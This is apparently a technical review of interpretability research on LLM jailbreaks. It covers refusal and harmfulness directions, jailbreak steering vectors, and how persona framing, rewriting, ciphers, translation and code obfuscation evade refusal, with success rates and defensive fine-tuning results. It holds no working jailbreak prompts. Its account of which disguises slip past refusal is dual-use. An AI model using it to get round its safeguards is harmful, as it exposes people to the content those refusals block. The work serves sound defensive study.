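Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks share an underlying mechanism. But one attack's vector can stop another even if the two work in completely different ways. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is stronger than its pressure to comply, and a plain harmful request produces a refusal signal of 4 and a pressure to comply of 1, written (4, 1). A persona attack weakens the refusal signal, giving (0, 1). An attack using style rules increases the pressure to comply, giving (4, 5). Both attacks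 succeed, and their vectors, (−4, 0) and (0, 4), are at right angles. Subtracting the persona vector from the style attack gives (8, 5), and subtracting the style vector from the persona attack gives (0, −3), so the model refuses in both cases.

A defence can also stop many kinds of attack without using a direction that the attacks share. *TERM* measures how widely a model spreads its attention while it writes, and shrinks or reverses one layer's updates when the spread rises well above its level for the prompt. On Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, it had better average results against seven attack families than seven other defences. So a defence's success against many attacks is only weak evidence that those attacks share a direction.

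### The part that does the work

Ball and colleagues then looked for what the vectors might share. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, and used the average difference in activations as a harmfulness direction. Most of the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from it, except in MPT. The researchers removed this direction from every jailbreak vector and repeated the steering. The table shows the share of previously successful attacks that still worked:

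| Model | Full jailbreak vectors | Harmfulness direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

The vectors became much less effective in every model except MPT. (The published table has identical figures for the two Llama 3 models in the middle column, including the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.) Yet the cosine similarities among the vectors of the four original models barely fell.

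Most of what makes the vectors similar seems to lie outside the component that accounts for much of their effect in stopping attacks. Clustering attacks by the cosine similarity of whole vectors could therefore easily group them by features that have little to do with refusal.

The removed direction may be partly a refusal direction, since adding it makes models refuse harmless questions. How much an attack suppresses the harmfulness signal doesn't predict how well the attack works. Poems and prompts with distracting tasks lowered the signal the most but didn't have the highest success rates. One persona attack lowered it much less in Qwen and succeeded more than 95% of the time.

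### What the design leaves out

The study started with named attack types and averaged the activations for each, so it can show that two types are similar but not that the boundaries between types should be drawn differently. Testing activation-based grouping would require clustering the individual prompts by their activations, without using the type labels.

Keeping only the attack types that worked reasonably often also makes a shared component more likely, because every attack in the comparison had gotten past refusal. The types that failed might have had quite different vectors.

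Ball and colleagues compared few attacks that encode the request. They left out Base64 and ROT13, which replaces each letter with another, from the start. They later dropped leetspeak, vowel removal and Italian from the main comparison because these had low success rates. One obfuscation attack succeeded often enough on MPT for them to include it there, and its vector stopped all the sampled attacks on that model. The rest of the main comparison consists largely of personas, formatting rules, instructions not to refuse and similar devices, which mostly exploit what *Jailbroken* calls competing objectives. The study therefore offers little evidence on whether these attacks resemble those that exploit mismatched generalization, which one would most expect to form a second group.

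### One refusal signal for every attack

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, make the stronger claim that most attacks work by weakening a single signal. They computed a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by subtracting average activations for 500 harmless instructions from those for 500 harmful ones. They then applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests. Two searched automatically for effective prompts, one used another language model to rewrite the requests, and one used templates written by people.

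For each attack, the researchers kept the prompts that worked and computed the average shift in activations from the plain versions. At every layer except the earliest ones, all four shifts pointed partly against the refusal direction, and did so much more than a random comparison.

They also tested whether the attacks could succeed without this shift. While the model processed a successful attack, they reset its activation along the refusal direction to the average for plain harmful requests, changing nothing else. This sharply reduced the success of all four attacks without making the model's answers worse.

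Resetting tests for a shared mechanism better than subtracting another attack's vector does. In the invented example, resetting would return the persona attack to (4, 1), where the model refuses, but would leave the style attack at (4, 5), where it would still succeed. The real attacks all behaved like the persona attack.

Attacks that produce similar activation vectors may still do so in different ways. If a model's decision to refuse depends heavily on one signal, any successful attack must weaken that signal, and restoring it will stop them all. A persona might weaken the signal by making the request look like fiction, and a translation by making the harmful words harder to recognize. Safety training might fix one of these weaknesses without fixing the other. This is the circularity problem again. Yu and colleagues increase the risk by using only successful prompts and by taking activations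 from the last token of the user's turn, where they expect the model to decide whether to refuse.

Their training results are more relevant to generalization. They trained the three models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal signal, which forced the models to rely on other evidence of harm. The method didn't use the attack prompts, yet the trained models resisted a wide range of attacks better. A weakness that many attacks share can therefore be a useful target for training. But the broad improvement doesn't show that this is the only weakness that matters, because some attacks may still benefit much less than others. Dividing attacks into groups may therefore still be useful.

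### Differences between layers

Early layers may preserve differences between attacks that later layers lose. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used t-SNE to plot activations for successful jailbreak prompts. The prompts clustered separately by attack method at layer 5, but by layer 30 they all lay in a region apart from harmless prompts.

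The early clusters may reflect little more than wording, since each method changes the text in recognizable ways. The later split is harder to explain as a difference between refusing and answering, because all the jailbreaks in the plot had succeeded and models normally answer harmless prompts too. It could reflect the harmful content of the coming answer or the unusual format of the prompts, and the distances in a t-SNE plot can't show which.

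Xu and colleagues also measured, at each layer, the difference between the average activations for an attack's successful and failed prompts. For most attacks, this difference was greatest in the final layers. It appeared abruptly near the output for a cipher attack but grew gradually from the middle layers for a translation attack. Their taxonomy puts both attacks in the same category, which covers methods that exploit specific weaknesses in a model.

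These two attacks also differ in success rate. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, translation worked 68.5% of the time and the cipher 9.5%, while on Claude 3.7 Sonnet the cipher did better, at 42.5% compared with 17% for translation. One attack's success rate was therefore a poor predictor of the other's, even though both belong to the same named category.

However, the layer measurements don't provide a better way to group attacks. They compare successes and failures within each attack, so they show the layers where a difference appears but not its direction. For example, the difference changed gradually across layers for both the translation attack and a template-based attack, but the two attacks could have moved the activations in opposite directions.

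### Evidence from newer models

The published study by Ball and colleagues includes a partial replication on three Llama models. These models resisted most of the original attacks, so the researchers used only two or three types on each, with 37 to 50 successful examples per model. Steering with jailbreak vectors left 0% to 18% of the attacks successful, compared with 57% to 85% for random vectors. The steering result therefore extends to models with stronger safety training, but two or three attack types are too few to show whether the types form groups.

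Vision-language models show a similar broad separation. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* found that activations for jailbreaks, refusals and harmless inputs were clearly separable in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. But the jailbreak and refusal groups are defined by the model's response, so they can't serve as test categories.

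Other work points to differences beyond the shared signal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines when a string that an attacker adds to the end of a request, made for one prompt or model, also works on another. Transfer was more common when the string pushed activations further from the refusal direction, and it also correlated with the size of shifts at right angles to that direction. Similarity in meaning between the prompts was only weakly related to transfer. This is some of the better evidence that activations can predict things that text can't, although it covers only one family of attacks.

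Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue against looking for one explanation of all jailbreaks. Their method starts with a successful attack and tries to make the model refuse by changing its activations as little as possible. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many features that people can try to interpret. At each step, the method replaces the value of one feature at one token with its value from the plain request. On Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average to restore the first word of the refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even with 20. On Gemma 3 27B, the new method needed about nine changes and worked reliably only from the middle layers onward.

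These results show that a few specific changes can explain why an attack worked, but not that the changes differ between attack types, because the main experiments count the changes without comparing them across the dataset's 35 attack methods. The one case the paper examines closely, a persona attack asking for illegal weapons, is consistent with both views. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, much as the shared-signal account would predict. The other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code, which could be specific to that persona.

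A useful next step would be to compare these lists of changes across many attacks and group the attacks by which features must be changed to restore refusal. This grouping would ignore differences that don't affect the model's behaviour. Kumar and Ahuja caution that the features can be hard to interpret, especially in early layers. In the same weapons example, for instance, the model refused after the last of five changes at layer 3, which strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

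## Placing requests by the model's harmfulness and refusal signals

Researchers can choose in advance what to measure instead of clustering whole activation vectors. One approach measures two signals for every variant: how strongly the model's activations represent the request as harmful, and how strongly they point toward refusal. Each variant can then be plotted by its two scores. A plain harmful request that the model refuses should score high on both, and an ordinary harmless request should score low on both. A disguise that gets the model to comply might lower one or both scores, so the variant's position on the plot would suggest why the disguise worked.

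### Two signals at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues first tested three models on plain harmful requests with and without the template markers that follow a user's message. Removing the markers lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. The models received the whole request either way, so refusal seems to depend partly on what they compute at those markers.

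The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the closing template. At each token they computed two cluster centres, one for harmful requests the model refused and one for harmless requests it accepted. They then looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused (such as a question about how to "sever" one's employment). An accepted harmful request should lie nearer the centre for refused harmful requests if activations group by harmfulness, and nearer the centre for accepted harmless requests if they group by behaviour.

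At the end of the instruction, the mistakes grouped mainly by harmfulness in all three models. After the closing template, they grouped mainly by refusal, starting in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. The researchers also tried neighbouring tokens and found none where both kinds of mistake fell on the side matching their harmfulness in all three models.

Averaging the difference in cosine similarity to the two centres over the model's $L$ layers gives one coordinate for each signal:

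$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_{\ell,\text{inst}},\mu_{\ell,\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h_{\ell,\text{inst}},\mu_{\ell,\text{harmless}})\right]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_{\ell,\text{post}},\mu_{\ell,\text{refused}}) - \cos(h_{\ell,\text{post}},\mu_{\ell,\text{accepted}})\right]$$

Here "inst" is the end of the instruction, "post" is the end of the closing template, and each $\mu$ is a cluster centre. A request with a positive $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ is closer on average to the harmful centre.

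### Evidence that the signals are separate

Subtracting one centre from the other at each token gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1, yet both can cause refusal. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its most effective layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

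Zhao and colleagues designed a reply inversion task to distinguish the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so detecting harm should now lead to the agreeable answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests turned "No" into "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests did the opposite. The same changes with the refusal direction mostly left the answers unchanged.

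The harmfulness result is convincing because a general push toward refusal would have produced more "No" answers. The refusal result is weaker. "No" is both a typical refusal word and the right answer for a harmless request, so adding the refusal direction favoured the answer the model would have given anyway. Subtracting it from a harmful request likewise favoured "Certainly", which was already correct. Either push could have hidden a change in the model's judgement of harm. In an online discussion of the paper, Zhao and colleagues said the direction may bring out refusal words directly, which is shallower than a decision to decline. They also applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had little effect otherwise.

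Later papers also separate the signals but disagree about how they are connected. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) uses the inversion task to distinguish attention heads that encode harmfulness from those involved in refusing. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very large increases along its harm-recognition direction did not increase refusal, unlike the result in Llama 3. The link may depend on the model or on how researchers find the directions.

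The harmfulness direction also varies more by topic than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other risk categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. In the inversion task, subtracting this direction from requests in the same category produced "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so 52% of the time. The direction for adult content also reached 100%, so some categories may share most of what affects the answer. A single harmfulness axis blends these topics, which is another reason to use the same requests in every variant.

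The axis also depends on the examples that define it. Zhao and colleagues used $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ to detect harmful text in a moderation dataset that differed from their original prompts. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, it detected 20% to 53% of the harmful text, depending on the category. After they added a few examples from the relevant category to the harmful centre, it detected 83% to 96%.

### Where disguised requests fall

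Zhao and colleagues also scored successful jailbreaks of three kinds. The table shows the share whose $\Delta_{\text{harm}}$ stayed positive, meaning that the model still placed them nearer the harmful centre:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings found by automatic search | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

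Most of these attacks got past refusal without removing the harmfulness signal. Persuasion removed it more often in the two Llama models, but the templates removed it more often in Qwen2. Attacks with the same label can also fall on both sides of the axis within one model.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, placed three other attack methods on a similar plane. They computed directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and measured how far successful attacks lay along each. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the methods occupied three different regions:

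- Persona framing kept the harmfulness signal but lost the refusal signal.
- Semantic rewriting, which rephrases the request, lost the harmfulness signal but kept the refusal signal.
- Code obfuscation, which hides the request in programming code, lost both and lay close to harmless prompts.

These positions suggest different remedies. If a model's activations signal harm under a persona, the model may need a stronger link from that signal to refusal. It may need to learn to recognize harm in rewritten or code-based requests if the signal is missing there.

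All the plotted attacks succeeded, so the model answered the rewritten requests even though its refusal signal was active. The refusal coordinate at that layer is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the model will refuse. The active signal also seems to conflict with the finding by Yu and colleagues that rewritten requests shifted activations against the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B. The two findings could both be right if rewriting a harmful request weakens the signal but leaves it stronger than for harmless requests.

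The pattern was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the main plot, persona framing and rewriting had moderate to high scores on both axes, with persona framing closer to plain harmful requests. According to the paper's layer-by-layer analysis, however, rewriting was negative on harmfulness in both models. Only code obfuscation was clearly in the same position as in the other model, overlapping with harmless prompts.

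### How the layer and token change the picture

In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. The two coordinates can still differ at layer 12 because they come from different tokens. But they measure much the same property there, so a plot from that layer can't cleanly distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Averaging over all layers, as Zhao and colleagues do, could blur the same distinction.

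Other models don't share this depth pattern. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 across most layers, with no peak like Llama's. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in activations that accompanies refusal in a multilingual model was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. So a tester can't assume that the same layer, or even the same relative depth, will give a useful plane in another model.

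Chua and colleagues also measured activations while the models wrote their answers, using the first 32 tokens of each response to build new directions. In both models, the three regions seen before the answer became two. Persona framing and rewriting clustered with plain harmful requests, while code obfuscation formed a separate region with weaker signals. This may partly reflect the harmful text the models were writing, and the plot used whichever token gave each attack type its peak signal. Because this method needs part of the response, it can't classify a prompt before the model responds.

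Choosing a token is harder still for models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) examined six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but the strong push toward refusal appeared only at the start of the answer. A refusal coordinate measured at the end of the prompt could miss that push.

It is also unsettled which token best captures harmfulness. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) finds a stronger harm signal at the final token of the whole prompt than at the first token or in an average over all tokens. This does not necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues. Models usually refuse plain harmful requests, so a refusal signal can also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

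A more serious doubt is that a harmfulness direction may mostly capture whether an instruction ends in a word or in punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) computed harmfulness directions at the last token of the instruction in small models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in prompts' harmfulness scores. This is probably because 84% of the harmful instructions used to build the direction ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

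Zhao and colleagues used some of the same datasets, and the refused harmless requests they quote end in question marks, so punctuation might explain part of their clustering. It would not easily explain the inversion results, since a punctuation direction shouldn't make a model answer that a harmless request could cause harm. When Chang and colleagues compared only prompts with the same last token, the harmfulness scores still correlated at 0.74 between most pairs of runs on the same data, so the scores reflect more than the last token.

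Disguises make this problem worse because they often change how the prompt ends. A persona prompt may end with the original request, a prompt with an automatically found string may end in gibberish, and a code prompt may end with a bracket. Their harmfulness scores could differ for that reason alone. A simple check would be to give every variant the same final sentence before recording activations.

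The refusal coordinate also depends on position. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on the same data and asked whether the model with the stronger refusal signal on a prompt was also less likely to answer it. The strength of this relationship, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.58 at the last token in layer 13 but only 0.31 at the second-to-last token in layer 11.

### How fine-tuning moved the attacks

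Chua and colleagues then trained the models to activate both signals together. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities of its activations with the two directions, each at its own token. The main penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{ref}}).$$

A persona prompt with a harmfulness value of 0.6 and a refusal value of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.4, all from the low refusal value. Training also applied similar penalties during responses, pushed both signals down for harmless prompts, and included example refusals. After training, the persona and rewriting clusters moved into the region of plain harmful requests in Llama and toward it in Qwen. Code obfuscation stayed near harmless prompts in both models.

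The table compares this method, called "coupled" training here, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Each score is an automatic judge's average rating, from 0 to 1, of how harmful the answers were, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and attack | Before training | Ordinary training | Coupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, persuasion | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
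| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rewriting | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, persuasion | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, code | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |

Ordinary training is the more informative comparison because it didn't directly target the plane's two signals. It sharply reduced harmful answers to rewritten and persuasive requests but increased them for code. A useful shift axis should predict such differences in how training carries over, and code's position near harmless prompts is consistent with this one. General caution could account for some of the reductions, since ordinary training also made both models refuse more harmless requests. But models given coupled training showed similar or larger reductions for persuasive requests, and on one standard test they refused fewer harmless requests than the original models did.

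Chua and colleagues suggest that the coupled training worked poorly against the code attack because the attack's activations had almost no component along either direction for the penalty to strengthen. That doesn't fit the formula, because cosine similarity responds most to a small rotation when two vectors are at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained none of the code attack's test prompts, and what the models learned from other requests generalized poorly to them. Different training data can narrow the gap. Training Llama on another dataset of preferred and rejected answers cut its score for code from 0.350 to 0.157, though the same method barely helped Qwen.

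### The plane as a set of shift axes

The evidence supports testing code obfuscation separately from rewriting and persuasion. It gives less support for separating persona framing from rewriting, because the published scores don't include the persona attack. Both clusters also moved toward plain harmful requests during coupled training, which doesn't suggest that holding out one would be a harder test than holding out the other. Putting code obfuscation in its own named category would have produced the same successful split without access to activations.

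Three methods are also too few to test the layout. Two signals that can each be present or absent allow four combinations, and plain harmful requests have both signals. In Llama, each of the three attacks showed a different one of the other three combinations, but with only one method in each, we can't tell whether a second persona attack would fall near the first. The split results for persuasion and templates in Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that many attack types won't each fall in a single region. A better test would use several methods of each type and check whether distance on the plane predicts carry-over better than the named categories do.

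The plane is more practical than free clustering because a tester can place a new prompt on it without choosing the number of groups or waiting for the model to answer. The harmfulness coordinate is more useful for this than the refusal coordinate, which is more prone to the circularity problem.

Using only two coordinates also discards every other difference between variants. Suppose three numbers describe a variant: harmfulness, refusal, and some feature of its format. Variants at (3, −1, 0) and (3, −1, 8) would occupy the same point on the plane, even if safety training on one had no effect on the other. The loss could be large, since Ball and colleagues found that the similarities among jailbreak vectors barely fell when they removed the harmfulness direction. Much of the discarded information may be irrelevant to safety, but we can't tell from the plane which parts matter.

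The region near harmless prompts is especially ambiguous. Chua and colleagues plotted only successful attacks, which the model must have decoded well enough to answer. If a test also included failed attacks, this region might contain both requests the model couldn't decode and requests it decoded but didn't represent as harmful.

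## Whether distinct directions do distinct work

Two groups of variants can lie far apart in activation space and still respond to safety training in the same way. If they do, holding one of them out would test very little. Researchers have studied a similar question by computing a direction for each of several kinds of refusal, then adding or removing each direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes in different ways. Adding any of these directions tends to make a model refuse more requests of every kind, while removing one sometimes has a more selective effect. These studies don't compare different disguises of the same request, so they apply to request variants only by analogy.

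### How far apart the directions are

Joad and colleagues used 11 sets of prompts from four public datasets. Six sets concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's capabilities, with prompts such as requests to transcribe audio or questions that treat the model as a person. Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. The last comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless prompts that sound dangerous). Its direction comes from comparing the test's harmful prompts with their harmless lookalikes, so it doesn't specifically represent mistaken refusals.

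Joad and colleagues describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical in Gemma 2 9B, but only 18 of the 55 pairs of directions fall in that range, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The lowest similarity is −0.06, between XSTest and incomplete requests, and the highest is 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Directions from different samples of the same category have an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

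The two clusters broadly match the named categories. One contains the safety sets and XSTest, and the other contains the capability and underspecified sets. However, all four sets in the second cluster come from CoCoNot. CoCoNot's safety set is in the first cluster, but it is closer to those four sets than any other safety set is. The dataset's style may therefore explain some of the geometry.

A similarity of 0.5 is also hard to interpret because 10 of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two refused sets and the harmless pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees. Their cosine similarity is then 0.5, whether or not the two kinds of refusal have anything else in common.

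In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. One prompt in each set asks for information the model can't have, such as an invented character's phone number, and another asks for information it shouldn't provide, such as a private person's number. The other two are closely worded versions that it should answer. At the layer where they were most similar, the knowledge and safety directions had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. Directions for different kinds of refusal can therefore look quite similar when topic and wording match.

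### Adding a direction

Joad and colleagues added each direction to the activations while Gemma processed 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest strength, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones, so the directions could differ only slightly in refusal rate.

Lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, the safety and XSTest directions made Gemma refuse 56% to 82% of harmless prompts, compared with 38% to 40% for the others. The weaker directions mostly needed a higher strength to have a similar effect. For example, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones at a strength of 60. The direction for help with crimes gave 98% and 66% at a strength of 30, so the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal was nearly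 the same. One exception was Qwen 7B, where the direction for incomplete requests left refusal at about half for both harmful and harmless prompts.

Different vectors can have the same effect if the rest of the model responds to only part of each. Suppose later layers respond only to the first of two numbers. The vectors (3, 0) and (3, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.45, but adding either one has the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this more generally. If $J$ is the matrix that approximates how a small change in activations changes the output, and $v_0$ is a vector that it maps to zero, then

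$$J(v+v_0) = Jv.$$

They also compared pairs of vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Similarity within a pair ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the two vectors had nearly equal effects. Two ineffective vectors would also have equal effects, so this comparison needs evidence that each vector changed the trait.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) provide more direct evidence about refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?* They computed refusal vectors by three methods in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, then traced which connections inside each model carried the vectors' effects. The vectors had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by about 90%. The connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of another.

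Adding different directions changes the reasons models give for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals that all cited the model's own limitations. Most safety directions produced refusals that mainly cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where safety was the most common reason even with the direction for questions that treat the model as a person.

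Joad and colleagues also tested whether topic caused the difference in style. They rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the topic, then computed new directions. Rewriting safety prompts as capability requests raised the number of capability-style refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three had small effects and two had none. The kind of refusal seems to influence the direction, but a refusal's style doesn't affect the attack success rate.

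### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why the directions act so similarly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $z_j$ is the strength of that feature. Training encourages accurate reconstruction while keeping most $z_j$ at zero. People interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 features per layer. At layer 20, about 91 of them are active at a time.

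For each prompt set, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 sets. They describe these as a shared core, alongside other features specific to certain styles or subjects. Adding the average direction of a set's top ten features again increased both refusal and over-refusal, while random features had much weaker effects.

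The overlap may overstate how much the refusals share. Because so few features are active at once, many of the 1,000 in a list may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and some of the agreement could then come from how the ranking breaks ties. Shared features can also be hard to interpret. On the combined data, a language model labelled one shared feature as a response to requests for harmful public messages, but on CoCoNot it labelled the same feature as a response to unsupported media requests. The feature may contribute to refusal in both cases, or it may respond to something else these prompts have in common.

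### Removing a direction

Ablation can reveal differences between directions that steering does not. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of a safety signal and a capability signal exceeds 3. A request for a weapon has signals (4, 0), and a request to transcribe audio has (0, 4). Steering by adding 4 to either signal makes the model refuse a harmless request at (0, 0), so the two signals have the same effect. But if we ablate the safety signal, the model answers the weapon request and still refuses the transcription request.

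Gemma showed a partial version of this pattern. Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction and tested the model on 47 prompts from each set, all of which it had originally refused. Refusal fell to 0–15% on the safety sets, but only to 34–45% on the capability and underspecified sets. Since more than half of the refusals on those non-safety sets also disappeared, the two kinds of refusal partly overlap. In Llama and Qwen, 11–49% of the non-safety prompts were still refused, but these figures are harder to interpret because the researchers had selected the prompts by Gemma's refusals.

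The effect of ablation also depends on how researchers compute the direction. In a second test, removing the direction computed from the WildGuardMix safety set reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Removing a direction computed from 32 other refused prompts, which were selected from the same dataset using its refusal labels, reversed 75.8%. This second direction's removal reversed 96% of refusals on safety-related prompts and 25% of refusals on other prompts. The same method was much less selective in Qwen 7B, where it reversed 92% and 76%, respectively.

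Joad and colleagues also report that removing a direction built from all 11 sets reversed 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models, which they take as evidence of a shared component. However, their appendix gives the 87% figure for a direction built from WildGuardMix alone. Removing directions built from evenly mixed prompts, without further filtering, reversed an average of only 27% to 46% of refusals. The evidence for a single component behind all 11 kinds of refusal is therefore weaker than the main result suggests.

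Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a clearer separation in Gemma 2 9B. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own hidden instructions. Directions separating each kind from ordinary questions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The researchers then removed the 250 autoencoder features most associated with each kind at layer 20:

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about hidden instructions refused |
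|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with hidden instructions | 95% | 35% |

Each ablation mainly affected its own category, and removing random features affected neither category. Two selective effects are stronger evidence than one, which could arise because one kind of refusal is easier to disrupt.

The separation is weaker when measured by what the model disclosed. An automatic judge rated compliance from 0 to 5. Removing the harm-related features raised the score for harmful requests by 0.85. Removing the other set raised the score for hidden-instruction questions by only 0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero, and most of the lost refusals became evasive answers. Each direction came from 10 prompts per category, and the ablation tests used 10 to 20, so the percentages are imprecise.

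The same study shows that steering can change a model's wording without changing its decision. Adding the harmful-request direction to questions about hidden instructions raised the frequency of words and phrases typical of safety refusals from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions, the frequency was 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions when the harmful-request direction was added, so a behavioural test that counted only refusals would have missed most of this effect.

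Ablation can also miss real differences. The invented model still refuses a request with signals (4, 4) after either signal is removed. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) reports a similar problem with two directions for moral reasoning. Adding them had separate effects, but removing them had almost no selective effect, and the paper describes this as consistent with redundant signals. An ablation with no selective effect therefore isn't good evidence that two groups share a mechanism.

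### Testing for independence

Even perpendicular directions can influence each other, because later layers may combine them. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore use a stricter criterion called representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected across layers. They found several refusal directions that met this criterion, which suggests that refusal can have more than one mechanism. But they found these directions by optimization, so the result doesn't establish which kinds of prompt depend on which direction.

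A practical way to test whether two directions have separate effects is to add one while repeatedly removing the other. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) did this with two directions related to how models use information in a prompt, and the added direction kept a significant effect in three of four tests. The same procedure could help check whether two groups of request variants depend on separate signals.

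Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, show how perpendicular directions can converge. For each of 11 risk categories, they computed a harmfulness direction $v_c$ from 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They then removed its overlap with a general harmfulness direction, scaled to length one as $\hat{v}_g$:

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\hat{v}_g.$$

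The result, $\tilde{v}_c$, is perpendicular to general harmfulness at that layer, but adding it usually increased the activations' alignment with general harmfulness at later layers, and did so more than adding random perpendicular directions. For example, suppose a layer changes $(x,y)$ into $(x+y,y)$. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. A grouping based on the first layer would therefore separate signals that partly merge at the next.

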